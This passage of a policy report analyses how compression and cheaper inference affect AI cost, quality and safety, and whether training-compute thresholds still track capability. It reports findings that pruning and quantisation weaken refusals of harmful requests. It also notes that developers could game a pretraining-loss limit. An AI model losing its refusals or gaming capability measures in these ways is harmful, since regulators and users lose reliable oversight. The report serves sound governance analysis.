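| Factorised into one-bit factors | about 9.5 billion | 1 | about 1.3 GB | about 10^10, plus as many bit operations | about 3 × 10^20 |

The table shows costs, not quality. The last row uses the method from *LittleBit* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which factorises each matrix and keeps only the sign of each entry in the factors, using one bit per entry. A small set of 16-bit scales restores some of the lost information about the entries' sizes. Together, the signs and scales take 0.1 bits per original parameter. Lee and colleagues then trained the compressed models on about a billion tokens, with the original as teacher.

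One-bit factors also replace some floating-point operations with bit operations, because multiplying by +1 or −1 only requires the chip to keep or flip a sign. For one layer of Llama2-7B at 0.3 bits per weight, Lee and colleagues calculate that the work falls from 90 million FLOP to 13 million FLOP plus 13 million bit operations. A FLOP count would leave out half of the remaining operations.

Some methods need no long recovery run. Samsung Research's *NanoQuant Efficient Sub 1 Bit Quantization of Large Language Models* describes compressing a 70-billion-parameter model 24-fold in 13 hours on a single H100. Even at the chip's peak speed, the compression would use less than 5 × 10^19 FLOP, or about four millionths of the example model's training compute. The compressed model fits on a consumer graphics card with 8 GB of memory.

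### Potential and measured speed

In theory, the factorised example model should run twice as fast at any batch size, because both the reading and the arithmetic halve. Tests on real chips have mostly found smaller gains, and sometimes slowdowns.

*Advancing SVD-based LLM Compression via Layer-Wise Error Model Search* (2026) timed factorised versions of Qwen3-8B on an A100, running four requests at a time, each with 1,024 tokens of input and 256 of output. Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LowRankArena*, retested five published factorisation methods under the same conditions, including serving software. *Activation- and Influence-Aware Ranks (AIR)* (2026) cites an earlier measurement of LLaMA-7B by Genzel and colleagues. In the table below, the potential speed-up is what users would get if running time fell in proportion to the parameters or FLOP removed. A measured figure below 1 means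 the compressed model was slower than the original.

| Model | Share removed | Potential speed-up | Measured speed-up | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 20% | 1.25 | 1.14 | *Advancing SVD-based LLM Compression via Layer-Wise Error Model Search* |
| Qwen3-8B | 60% | 2.5 | 1.61 | same |
| Qwen3-8B | 80% | 5 | 2.01 | same |
| Llama-3.1-8B, long prompts | 40% | 1.67 | 1.06 | Shao and colleagues |
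| Llama-3.1-8B, long answers | 40% | 1.67 | 0.68 | same |
| LLaMA-7B | 58% of FLOP | 2.4 | 0.65 | *Activation- and Influence-Aware Ranks (AIR)* |

The effect on speed differs between the two stages of answering a request. The model first processes the whole prompt at once, which keeps the chip busy with arithmetic, so reducing the arithmetic helps. In Shao and colleagues' test with long prompts, the wait for the first token fell from 3.4 seconds to 1.0. The model then writes its answer one token at a time. In the test with long answers, the time for the whole request rose from 15.1 seconds to 22.4.

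*Activation- and Influence-Aware Ranks (AIR)* attributes the missing speed-up to memory bandwidth. In this second stage, speed is limited by how fast chips can read weights from memory, so removing arithmetic does not help. That cannot be the whole explanation, because a factorised model also has fewer weights to read. Shao and colleagues also point to the software. Factorisation replaces each large multiplication with two smaller ones, each with its own start-up time, and chip makers have tuned their software for the large ones.

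Better software recovers some of the speed. In *FlashSVD v1.5*, Wu, Shao and colleagues (2026) report that their serving program for factorised models made token generation 1.48 times as fast on average, and up to 2.55 times as fast. Achieving the potential savings in the table therefore depends partly on engineering effort, and a model's running cost could fall again with no further change to its weights.

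Gains can be larger when memory is limited. *Complete-SVD* (2026) ran Llama 2-7B on an older graphics card with 16 GB of memory. A compressed version with 40 percent of the original parameters was about four times as fast as the original when serving 128 requests at once. At 256 requests, the original ran out of memory, while the compressed version reached its highest speed.

Speed-ups reported for extreme compression can also overstate the gain for a whole model. Lee and colleagues report an 11.6-fold speed-up at 0.1 bits per weight, but they measured it on a single layer with the dimensions of a 70-billion-parameter model. A layer with the dimensions of Llama2-7B ran 3.3 times as fast. The whole of Llama2-7B ran 2.46 times as fast, at 203 tokens per second instead of 83, partly because attention and some other steps still used the ordinary software.

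### What compression does to quality

*Compression Technique Interactions in Small Language Models* (2026) tested quantisation and pruning on the same small models, so the two can be compared directly. The table includes some of its results alongside those of the factorisation studies. Each score is an average over several benchmarks, which differ between studies, so only the change within each row is comparable.

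| Model | Change | Average score before and after (%) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 8 bits | 64.2 → 64.1 | *Compression Technique Interactions in Small Language Models* |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 bits | 64.2 → 63.0 | same |
| Qwen3-4B | 30% pruned, with recovery training | 64.2 → 62.2 | same |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Factorised, 20% removed, best of five methods | 71.6 → 59.0 | Shao and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Factorised, 40% removed, best of five methods | 71.6 → 50.4 | same |
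| DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters) | Experts factorised, 30% removed | 79.3 → 78.0 | Chen and colleagues |
| Kimi-K2 (1 trillion parameters) | Experts factorised, 24% removed | 82.4 → 81.1 | same |
| Llama2-13B | One-bit factors, 0.3 bits per weight | 64.8 → 45.9 | Lee and colleagues |

Quantisation to 4 bits gives the best trade-off in the table, cutting memory to a quarter while losing about one point of accuracy. Factorising a dense model loses much more accuracy. Guessing would score 36 percent on the tests used for the two Llama models, so removing 40 percent of Llama-3.1-8B's parameters eliminated well over half of its advantage over guessing. Shao and colleagues left out recovery training to compare the methods themselves, and a developer who added it would probably do better. Their results also suggest caution about older studies, because one method, ASVD, lost four points on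 the original LLaMA-7B with 20 percent of the parameters removed, but reduced the newer Llama-3.1-8B to guessing.

It is therefore arithmetically possible to halve the example model's FLOP by factorisation, but doing so would probably reduce quality considerably or require substantial recovery training. Much larger models may lose less quality. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2 lost little, though the method used on them also exploits similarities between experts, and a dense model has no experts.

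Compressing Llama2-13B to 0.1 bits per weight shrinks it 31-fold, from 26.06 GB to 0.84 GB, and raises its perplexity from 4.88 to 15.09. The reduction is smaller than the 160-fold cut from 16 bits to 0.1 because Lee and colleagues left the first and last parts of the model at 16 bits. The compressed model still writes grammatical sentences, but its facts become unreliable. A version of Phi-4 compressed to this level, asked to continue a sentence about the *Mona Lisa*, described the painting as a statue. Lee and colleagues also list a 70-fold reduction for Llama2-70B, but this figure covers only storage, because they lacked the computing resources for recovery training at that size. *LittleBit-2*, a follow-up, traces much of the damage to the orientation of the factors before rounding, which suggests better methods could reduce it.

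### Reasoning and safety

A compressed model's average score can hide a larger loss in reasoning. *UniComp* (2026) compared quantisation, pruning and distillation on Llama-3.1-8B. A pruned version kept 84 percent of the original's performance on knowledge tests but only 40 percent on reasoning. A distilled version kept 92 percent on knowledge and 47 percent on reasoning. The quantised versions kept more than 97 percent on knowledge but lost some performance on difficult reasoning and on languages other than English.

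Factorisation shows a similar pattern. In Shao and colleagues' study, removing 20 percent of Qwen3-8B's parameters with ASVD lowered its score from 70 to 64 percent on general tests, but from 73 to 46 percent on mathematics questions. DeepSeek-V3's score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for strong school students, fell from 47.3 to 40.6 percent after Chen and colleagues compressed it. Qwen3-235B gained three points on that test in the same study, so some of these differences are noise.

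Poorer reasoning can also cancel the saving. *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026) cites work by Lucas and colleagues in which pruned reasoning models wrote longer reasoning and so took more compute to run. If compression halves the FLOP per token but the model writes twice as many tokens, the answer takes as much compute as before. Ordinary pruning methods may cause this because engineers tune them on prompts, while a reasoning model spends most of its time processing its own output. Lucas and colleagues added the model's own reasoning to the tuning data to correct the problem.

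Compression can change individual answers even when average accuracy barely changes. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) summarises a study by Dutta and colleagues in which quantisation reduced accuracy by less than 2 percent, yet 5 to 13.6 percent of answers switched between right and wrong, with most of the switches cancelling out. In a test of social bias, *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (2026) found that models quantised to 3 bits gave biased answers on 6 to 21 percent of the items where they had originally shown no bias.

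Compression can also weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests. *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that, in models that take both images and text, safety declined gradually under light pruning and then sharply between 30 and 50 percent pruning. Quantisation to 4 bits preserved refusals better. A developer who ran safety tests only on the 16-bit original would miss such changes.

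### Savings from the serving software

Serving software can cut costs without changing the weights. Batching saves the most, cutting chip time per token by up to about 300-fold for the example model. Modern serving programs keep batches full by admitting a new request as soon as another finishes.

Memory limits batch size, because the model stores intermediate values, called the key-value cache, for every token in each request's context. With 80 layers and a width of 10,200, the example model needs 3.3 MB per token at 16 bits, or 26 GB for a request of 8,000 tokens. Four H100s have 320 GB in total, which leaves room for four such requests after loading the 16-bit weights, or ten after loading the 4-bit weights. Quantisation can therefore also reduce costs by allowing larger batches.

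At 61,000 tokens of context, the cache for a single request takes up as much memory as the 16-bit weights, and the chip has to read all of it to produce each new token, which slows generation. *The qs Inequality* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V3 on 64 chips generates less than 1 percent as many tokens per second at 128,000 tokens of context as it does at 1,000.

Storing the cache in 8 bits instead of 16 halves its size. Many models are also designed to share cached values between attention heads, which makes the cache several times smaller. Ordinary factorisation does not shrink the cache, because the model expands each result to full length before storing it. *IO-SVD* (2026) instead stores the short list of r values and expands it when needed. This adds arithmetic but reduces memory traffic, so it is worthwhile when the chip is waiting for memory.

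Speculative decoding also uses extra arithmetic to save time. A small draft model proposes several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass and keeps those before the first one it rejects. With a suitable acceptance rule, the output has the same probability distribution as if the large model had generated it alone.

Suppose a draft model with one billion parameters proposes four tokens at a time for the example model, which accepts each with a probability of 80 percent. Each pass of the large model then yields 3.4 tokens on average, including the one it adds. For a single user, the time per token falls from 61 milliseconds to about 19, because the chip reads the large model's weights once for several tokens. FLOP per token rises by half, to 3 × 10^11, because the large model also processes the tokens it rejects. The gain in speed disappears in large batches, where arithmetic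 already limits speed.

### How fast prices fall, and how much is due to compression

Compression is one of several reasons why AI services get cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that prices fell five- to tenfold a year, but the rate depended heavily on the level of performance. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest band of scores and only 1.7-fold for the lowest. An earlier study by Cottier and colleagues estimated that token prices fell between 10- and 1,000-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues' figures were lower partly because they priced whole benchmark runs, which include the extra tokens that reasoning models generate.

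To isolate technical progress, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at models with public weights, since any company can serve these and competition keeps margins thin. They then divided out the fall in hardware prices. The remainder, about threefold a year, includes quantisation and distillation, but also better training data and new model designs. They do not estimate the share due to compression.

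A threefold fall in price each year comes to nearly sixfold over the 19 months studied. A provider that moved from 16-bit to 4-bit weights in that time would have cut the amount of weight data it read fourfold, which could account for most of the fall in an extreme case. Providers with large batches would have gained less, and those that already used 8 bits could have gained at most twofold. The step is hard to repeat because quality drops quickly below 4 bits, so this kind of compression can produce a large fall in price once but cannot sustain a threefold fall every year.

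New designs can have larger effects. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* cites DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts model, which uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, reducing arithmetic 18-fold compared with using them all. Unlike compression, this design is chosen before training, so it also reduces training compute.

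## Whether training compute still indicates capability when inference gets cheaper

Compression can cut the cost of running a model severalfold while its training compute barely changes. A defender of compute thresholds can accept this and still argue that the law classifies the model correctly:

1. A threshold should pick out highly capable models.
2. Training compute predicts how capable a model is.
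3. Compression adds no capability and removes little.
4. The classification is therefore as accurate after compression as it was before.

The claim about compression holds for a single answer, but not for a user with a fixed budget and a reliable way to check answers, because that user can afford more attempts when inference is cheaper. The link between training compute and capability has also weakened, mostly because training methods have improved.

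### Two aims that need different thresholds

Lawmakers may want to find the most advanced models of the day, or every model above a fixed level of capability, such as the ability to break into a well-defended network. Erben and colleagues recommend using training compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They consider it less suitable for tracking a fixed level, because better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed to reach that level.

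The two aims require moving a threshold in opposite directions. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) cites an estimate by Epoch AI, a research group, that the compute used to pre-train language models grew about fivefold a year from 2020 to 2024. At that rate, a threshold that kept up with the leading models would rise from 10^25 to 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP in two years. If better algorithms also cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year, a threshold for that capability would fall from 10^25 to 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP over the same two years. The first threshold would then be more than 200 times the second. The example model, at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, would drop below the rising threshold within two months but stay above the falling one indefinitely.

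The AI Act mixes these aims. It defines high impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, but a model that can help someone cause serious harm can still do so after a better one appears. An argument for the Act's approach is that officials have limited time and should focus on the newest models, because nobody yet knows their risks, while defences against older models may have improved.

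Compression hardly matters if a threshold is meant to find the leading models, because a compressed version rarely leads the field. It matters more if the threshold is meant to find every model above a fixed level of capability, because a compressed version that still exceeds that level can do the same harm at lower cost.

### Training compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler defend training compute as an "initial filter", which needs only a rough link with capability because tests come afterwards. Erben and colleagues take a similar view, calling training compute the best available proxy before deployment, but they report that the correlation between pre-training compute and capability has weakened. Their reasons include models that reason at length before answering, synthetic training data, and self-play, in which a model learns by competing against itself.

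If a compute threshold covers a weak model, the developer pays for unnecessary tests. If it misses a capable one, the law may require no tests at all.

Most criticism of compute thresholds concerns capable models that fall below the thresholds. Sara Hooker, a machine learning researcher, argued in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly. She pointed to small recent models that outperform much larger older ones. For example, Llama 3 8B (2024) outperforms Falcon 180B (2023). By the 6ND formula, Llama 3 8B took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP to train and Falcon 180B took about 4 × 10^24, more than five times as much.

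Developers who use similar methods still usually get more capability from more compute, so training compute can still indicate capability among models of the same year. Comparisons between models of different years show only that a threshold needs updating, which the AI Act allows.

Work after the main training run causes a harder problem, because it can add a lot of capability with very little compute. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, Epoch AI, 2023) surveyed techniques such as prompting, tool use and fine-tuning. Most improved benchmark results by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some by more than a twentyfold increase would. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1 percent of the original training compute. If fine-tuning improved the example model as much as a fivefold increase in training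 compute would, the model would perform like one trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, but its recorded total would rise to 1.21 × 10^25 FLOP at most.

Reinforcement learning can also produce large gains. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. Their pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after its main training run, was nearly equal, but o3 scored 149 for capability and GPT-4o scored 127. Lorica credits reinforcement learning with much of the difference.

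The European and Californian rules count compute used for reinforcement learning, so a model's total rises when its developer does more of it. However, the capability gained per operation varies widely, and a FLOP total counts every operation equally. According to Ord, xAI used about 10^26 FLOP for the later training of its Grok 4 model, reportedly about as much as for pre-training, and performance does not seem to have improved much.

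### The dispute over 10^25 and 10^26

In late 2026, the American debate turned to whether 10^26 FLOP was still the right threshold. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had circulated a draft federal bill with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Politico published a leaked copy in October.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that this would cover too many companies. In a 17 October post, partly reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he asked whether 10^25 FLOP was still the frontier. He thought some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to "true frontier companies", but warned that as written "it will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

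David Sacks addressed the subject again on 30 November. He argued that the rule could help established companies against their rivals because large laboratories could afford compliance more easily than small ones, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). The article puts leading models at about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold.

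This comparison became doubtful four days later, when Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish announced that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology news site, adds that some of these models advanced the frontier and that some used much less than that. McCandlish attributed many recent gains to better algorithms. He expected progress to speed up as AI does more of the algorithms research, even if training runs do not grow much.

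*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training, which makes it comparable with the legal totals. But the figure describes "most" models, which may not include the largest. In a reply to the post, Vladimir Nesov guesses that Anthropic's biggest models, Mythos and Fable, used more than 10^26 FLOP.

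McCandlish concluded that a training compute threshold of 10^26 operations could miss capable models if used alone. He said that relying on it had left an incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, outside regulation. Anthropic had supported California's SB 53 as a starting point, and since June 2026 it has recommended a threshold of 10^25 operations for models from large developers. McCandlish also wanted regulators to consider what models can do and how much AI is speeding up research.

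McCandlish's figures weaken the claim that 10^25 FLOP is far below the frontier. If a model that advanced the frontier took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, it used less than ten times that amount. The figures also undermine the reply to Hooker, because developers in the same year may differ a lot in how much capability they get from each operation. McCandlish believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, though he acknowledges that he cannot see their data.

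Sacks's point about cost still holds, because a well-funded start-up can afford a training run of 10^25 FLOP. The run costs about $14 million on H100s at 40 percent of peak speed and $2 per chip-hour, and better chips will make it cheaper. Anthropic's recommendation would exempt small companies if a bill defined "large developer" by revenue or spending, but start-ups that grow quickly could still be covered.

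McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, which makes his recommendation look less self-serving. But this does not answer Sacks, because a rule can burden Anthropic and still burden a smaller rival more. A low threshold also does not make a law strict. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) criticises the same draft for being much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which started at 10^26.

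McCandlish and Sacks disagree largely about which mistake is worse. McCandlish worries about capable models that escape scrutiny, and Sacks about small companies that pay for scrutiny they do not need. Better data on training compute would show how many models lie between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, but not how to weigh the two mistakes.

### More attempts for the same money

Compression usually makes each answer slightly worse, and sometimes much worse, but it also lets a user buy more answers on the same budget. Suppose the example model solves a hard programming task in 5 percent of attempts, the attempts are independent, and the user has a program that reliably recognises a correct solution. The chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is then 1 − 0.95^k.

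| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 4 | 19% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 40 | 87% |

If a user can afford ten attempts and the cost of each falls to a quarter, the same budget covers forty attempts, and the chance of success rises from 40 to 87 percent. Factorisation could in theory halve the cost, which would raise the chance from 40 to 64 percent.

Quantisation can have a similar effect by saving memory, even though it leaves FLOP per token unchanged. Four H100s have room for four attempts of 8,000 tokens at once with 16-bit weights, and ten with 4-bit weights. In both cases, the chips read about 300 GB to add one token to every attempt, so ten attempts take about as long as four. The chance that at least one succeeds rises from 19 to 40 percent, provided that quantisation does not reduce the 5 percent success rate of each attempt.

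Lower quality offsets some of the gain from cheaper inference. If compression halves the cost of an attempt, the user breaks even when the success rate falls from 5 to about 2.5 percent. The pruned Llama model that kept only 40 percent of its reasoning performance would fall below this point. If its success rate fell from 5 to 2 percent, 20 attempts would have a 33 percent chance of success, compared with 40 percent for ten attempts with the original.

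A model's chance of success on each attempt varies from task to task. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown, Juravsky and colleagues gave the model DeepSeek-Coder-V2 a set of real software bugs to fix. It fixed 15.9 percent of them with one attempt per bug and 56 percent with 250. If each attempt had had an independent 15.9 percent chance of success on every bug, 250 attempts would have fixed practically all of them. Instead, the model fixed some bugs often and others rarely or never.

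The gain also depends on how easily the user can check the answers. Software tests and proof checkers can pick out one good answer among forty. Checking a laboratory procedure may require running the experiment, which costs far more than the inference. A user with no checker could choose the most common answer, but if the model is right only 5 percent of the time, that answer will often be wrong.

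One reply is that compression makes extra attempts cheaper, but those attempts only bring out capability the model already had. A model that succeeds once in 20 tries could already do the task before anyone compressed it, and a thorough test of the original would have found this.

Whether that reply works depends on what "capability" means. Compression adds nothing to what a model can do with an unlimited budget, but it can add a great deal to what the model can do for $10. The AI Act compares models with the most advanced ones but sets no budget for the comparison. A budget seems necessary for assessing risk, because few attackers can pay for unlimited attempts.

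### How far inference can replace training

Besides making more attempts, a user can let the model reason for longer before it answers. With 2 × 10^14 FLOP, the original example model generates 1,000 tokens and the factorised version generates 2,000. OpenAI's 2024 announcement of o1 included a chart in which the model's score on a difficult mathematics test rose with the compute used per question.

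Ord draws on an estimate by Villalobos and Atkinson of Epoch AI that using ten times as much inference compute on a task can improve performance as much as using 3 to 10 times as much pre-training compute. The gains often level off after inference compute has grown by a few orders of magnitude. The estimate dates from 2023, before developers began training models to reason at length, so the ratio may now be different.

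If the rate also holds for smaller steps, doubling inference compute would be worth roughly 1.4 to 2 times as much training compute. If compressing the example model by factorisation halved its inference cost without reducing quality, a user with a fixed budget would get the performance of a model trained with about 1.7 to 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, although its recorded training compute would still be 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

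By the same calculation, a model below the threshold, trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, would need 1.7 to 2.9 times as much inference to match one trained with 10^25. Compression could lower the cost of inference enough to offset this, so the user's bill would not rise. As inference gets cheaper, a fixed threshold therefore covers a smaller share of what users can achieve on a given budget.

Ord finds that extra inference helps most on tasks where someone can verify the answer objectively, as in some mathematics and programming, and on tasks that take people a long time. Users can also vary the amount, for example using 1,000 times as much on a hard problem as on an easy one. This matters for misuse because more models become capable enough when someone needs only a few good answers, such as information for obtaining a biological weapon, and can pay a high price for each.

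Heavy inference requirements also limit how widely a new model can spread. If a model needs 100 times as much inference to reach a given level of performance, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies. Stealing the model's weights also becomes less attractive, because the thief has to pay to run it. Compression that halves the inference compute weakens both limits, because the same chips can run twice as many copies and a stolen model is cheaper to use.

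Ord treats inference during training separately. A developer can have a model work on a problem for a long time and then train the next model on the results, as OpenAI reportedly did when it used o1 to produce training data for o3. Under the European rules, the compute used to generate such private data counts towards the new model's total, so the total includes at least some of this inference.

More efficient inference reduces the compute counted for generating training data. In the synthetic-data version of the example model, an earlier model used 2 × 10^24 FLOP to write 10 trillion tokens. If the developer had factorised the earlier model first, writing the same amount of text would have taken 10^24 FLOP, and the new model's total would have fallen from 1.4 × 10^25 to 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. If the text were equally good, the new model would be just as capable. The effect would be larger for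 a developer that uses most of its compute to generate samples for reinforcement learning.

### Wider access at the same capability

Cheaper inference also lets more people use a model, even if it doesn't improve the model's answers. At 4 bits, the example model's weights fit on one H100 instead of three, so renting the hardware costs $2 an hour instead of $6.

When inference gets cheaper, wider access can matter more than extra attempts per user. Suppose a fourfold saving lets one user make 40 attempts instead of ten. That user's chance of success rises from 40 to 87 percent, or about 2.2-fold. If the saving instead lets four users make ten attempts each, the expected number of users who succeed rises fourfold. The total number of attempts is the same, but a single user's later attempts are often wasted because an earlier one has already succeeded.

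Training compute was never a good measure of access. Two models trained with the same amount of compute can differ greatly in size and price, and a developer can restrict one to a few customers while publishing the weights of the other. Defenders of compute thresholds can therefore leave access to other rules, such as those based on the number of users, but they cannot do the same with extra attempts, because these change what a single user can accomplish with the model.

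### Three models with the same running cost

Training compute is hardest to use as an indicator of capability when models need the same compute to run but were produced in different ways. A developer could produce a 50-billion-parameter model by factorising the example model, training a smaller model directly on the same 20 trillion tokens, or distilling the example model into a student on a trillion tokens. Each version takes up 100 GB at 16 bits and uses about 10^11 FLOP per token.

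| How the developer makes the model | Training compute counted under European rules (FLOP) | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| Factorisation with recovery training | 1.2 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Direct training on 20 trillion tokens | 6 × 10^24 | No |
| Distillation on 1 trillion tokens | 5 × 10^23 | No |

The factorised model is not necessarily the best of the three. A formula that Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues fitted in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) predicts a model's loss from its parameters and training tokens:

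- loss ≈ 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

For 20 trillion tokens, this gives a loss of 1.84 for a model with 100 billion parameters and 1.86 for one with 50 billion, so the smaller model's perplexity would be only about 2 percent higher. Factorisation does much more damage in published tests. Even with Sinha and Fleuret's best method, removing 20 percent of LLaMA-7B's parameters raised its perplexity by 21 percent. A model as large as the example may tolerate factorisation better, and recovery training would help, but the directly trained model could well be more capable. The law would then impose extra duties on the weaker model but not the stronger one.

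It is reasonable to treat the factorised model and its original as one model, because the developer still has the more capable original and can run it at any time. Treating them as one ensures that someone tests the stronger version. This justification does not apply to the directly trained model. However, that model's total training compute is only half that of the example model, and any fixed threshold will separate some similar models.

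The distilled model is harder to dismiss as a case that falls just below the threshold. Its counted training compute is 24 times lower than the factorised model's, mainly because the European rules leave out the compute used to train its teacher. If the distilled model learned most of what the teacher could do, the total would greatly understate its capability.

### Adding inference to the score

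One possible repair is to add inference compute to the legal measure. Because both quantities range over many powers of ten, a law could use their logarithms and give inference a weight w:

- score = log10(training compute) + w × log10(inference compute per answer)

Epoch AI's exchange rate, at which ten times as much inference is worth 3 to 10 times as much training, suggests that w lies between 0.48 and 1. The table applies both values to a 1,000-token answer. It sets the legal limit at the score of a model with 10^25 FLOP of training and 2 × 10^14 FLOP per answer, which keeps the present threshold unchanged for models that use the same inference compute per answer as the original.

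| | Score with w = 1 | Score with w = 0.48 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal limit | 39.30 | 31.86 |
| Example model | 39.38 | 31.94 |
| Factorised version | 39.08 | 31.80 |

The factorised version drops below the limit at both weights. Even if it gave exactly the same answers as the original, its lower inference compute would count as lower capability, so a developer could escape regulation by making its model more efficient.

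The score also doesn't rise above its original value when users put the saved compute into more attempts. If a user makes two attempts with the factorised model, using as much compute as one attempt with the original, inference compute returns to 2 × 10^14 FLOP and the score to 39.38, even though the user is more likely to succeed.

A regulator could correct this by counting the compute that the original model would have needed for the same results. Two attempts would then count as 4 × 10^14 FLOP, and the score with w = 1 would rise to 39.68. But the regulator would first need a capability test to establish that the answers were equally good. It would also have to choose a standard task, since users decide how long a model works on each problem.

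### Moving the threshold

Regular updates would account for some of the changes in training, but compression does not make clear whether the threshold should rise or fall. If officials want it to keep pace with the largest training runs, they should raise it. A European threshold of 10^26 would reduce the number of companies with extra duties, but if McCandlish's figures are right, the presumption would no longer cover most of the Claude models released in 2026.

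If officials want the threshold to keep marking the same capability for a user with a fixed budget, they should lower it as inference gets cheaper. By Epoch AI's exchange rate, halving inference costs would justify lowering it from 10^25 to between 5 × 10^24 and 7 × 10^24 FLOP. Better training methods would justify a further cut. Nesov guesses that methods introduced in 2026 gave Anthropic as much capability as about three times the compute would have given it without them.

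A lower threshold would apply to every model, including those nobody has compressed. Officials would adjust for an average saving, but actual savings range from large to negative.

A law could instead cover the 10 or 20 models with the most training compute, so lawmakers would not have to predict how much compute will grow. However, developers usually keep their totals secret for competitive reasons, so a company planning a training run could not tell whether its model would be covered. A regulator could collect the totals in confidence and publish a new threshold each year, which would give developers a fixed number to plan around.

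### Capability tests and pretraining loss

Training compute only estimates capability, which tests can measure directly. Tests can also account for cheaper inference if testers fix a budget. Suppose $10 per task buys ten attempts with the original example model. The model would succeed 40 percent of the time within that budget. An equally accurate version that cost half as much per attempt would get twenty attempts and succeed 64 percent of the time. Testing at several budgets would show whether compression had allowed more users to afford a dangerous task.

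However, a developer can't test a model until it exists, and a model may need protection from theft before its training is finished. Test results also depend on the tester's skill. A tester who uses poor prompts or no tools could miss gains as large as those Davidson and colleagues surveyed.

Pretraining loss would be a measure between training compute and capability tests. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed it as one that companies could share. Under the proposal, as described in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), developers would set common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's loss figures in response.

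Unlike training compute, loss improves when a developer finds a better algorithm. OpenAI published loss figures for 13 of its models trained since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed set of its own code kept out of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that loss, measured as the logarithm of perplexity, fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. The figures track loss over time, not against compute, so larger training runs could explain part of the change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a commenter who prefers loss to compute alone because greater efficiency seems to account for much of the recent speed-up in AI research.

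But loss leaves out everything after pre-training. Kaplan notes that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, so GPT-4o and o3 could have similar losses and very different capability scores. Training compute is the better measure here because the legal totals include reinforcement learning. According to Lorica, Anthropic is also concerned that a limit on loss would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems, and that companies could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

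Developers could also manipulate the measure. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) points out that a company could build a very capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly, so its measured loss would understate its ability. The paper still supports a limit on loss as useful alongside other measures. Pachocki himself listed the difficulty of comparing companies as a problem, and figures based on OpenAI's private code illustrate that difficulty.

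A loss limit would not solve the problem of cheaper inference either. Factorisation usually makes a model's predictions slightly worse, so its loss rises. Under the limit, the compressed model would count as less capable, even if cheaper inference let a user afford enough extra attempts to get better results.

### Company spending

Another approach is to regulate companies instead of individual models. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), suggested annual spending on AI research and development as a possible trigger. California already uses revenue to decide which developers have the heaviest duties, but only after one of their models has passed 10^26 operations.

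A spending trigger would avoid several problems with training compute. Spending includes failed experiments, research on algorithms and the generation of training data, regardless of the final model's training compute. A company such as Anthropic would remain covered even if it learned to train its best models with less than 10^25 FLOP. Most start-ups would be exempt, which is what Sacks wanted. Compressing a model would not change whether the rule covers its developer.

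A spending trigger that included the cost of serving customers would repeat the fault of the combined score. If a company spent $600 million a year on serving and halved that cost, its total spending would fall by $300 million even though its models could do as much as before. Counting only research and development would prevent this, but companies would then have to separate that spending from the cost of serving. The same chips often do both kinds of work, and a company could describe generating training data as serving customers.

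A spending trigger would also miss capable models from small companies. At $2 per chip-hour, the example model's pre-training costs about $17 million, far below the hundreds of millions that would identify the largest developers. A company that distilled or compressed someone else's model could spend even less. Lawmakers could cover these cases by requiring capability tests for any model above a modest compute threshold and adding the continuing duties for companies that spend heavily. A small developer would then pay for testing, and would have further duties only if its model showed a dangerous capability in those tests.

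## When a compressed model counts as the same model or a new one

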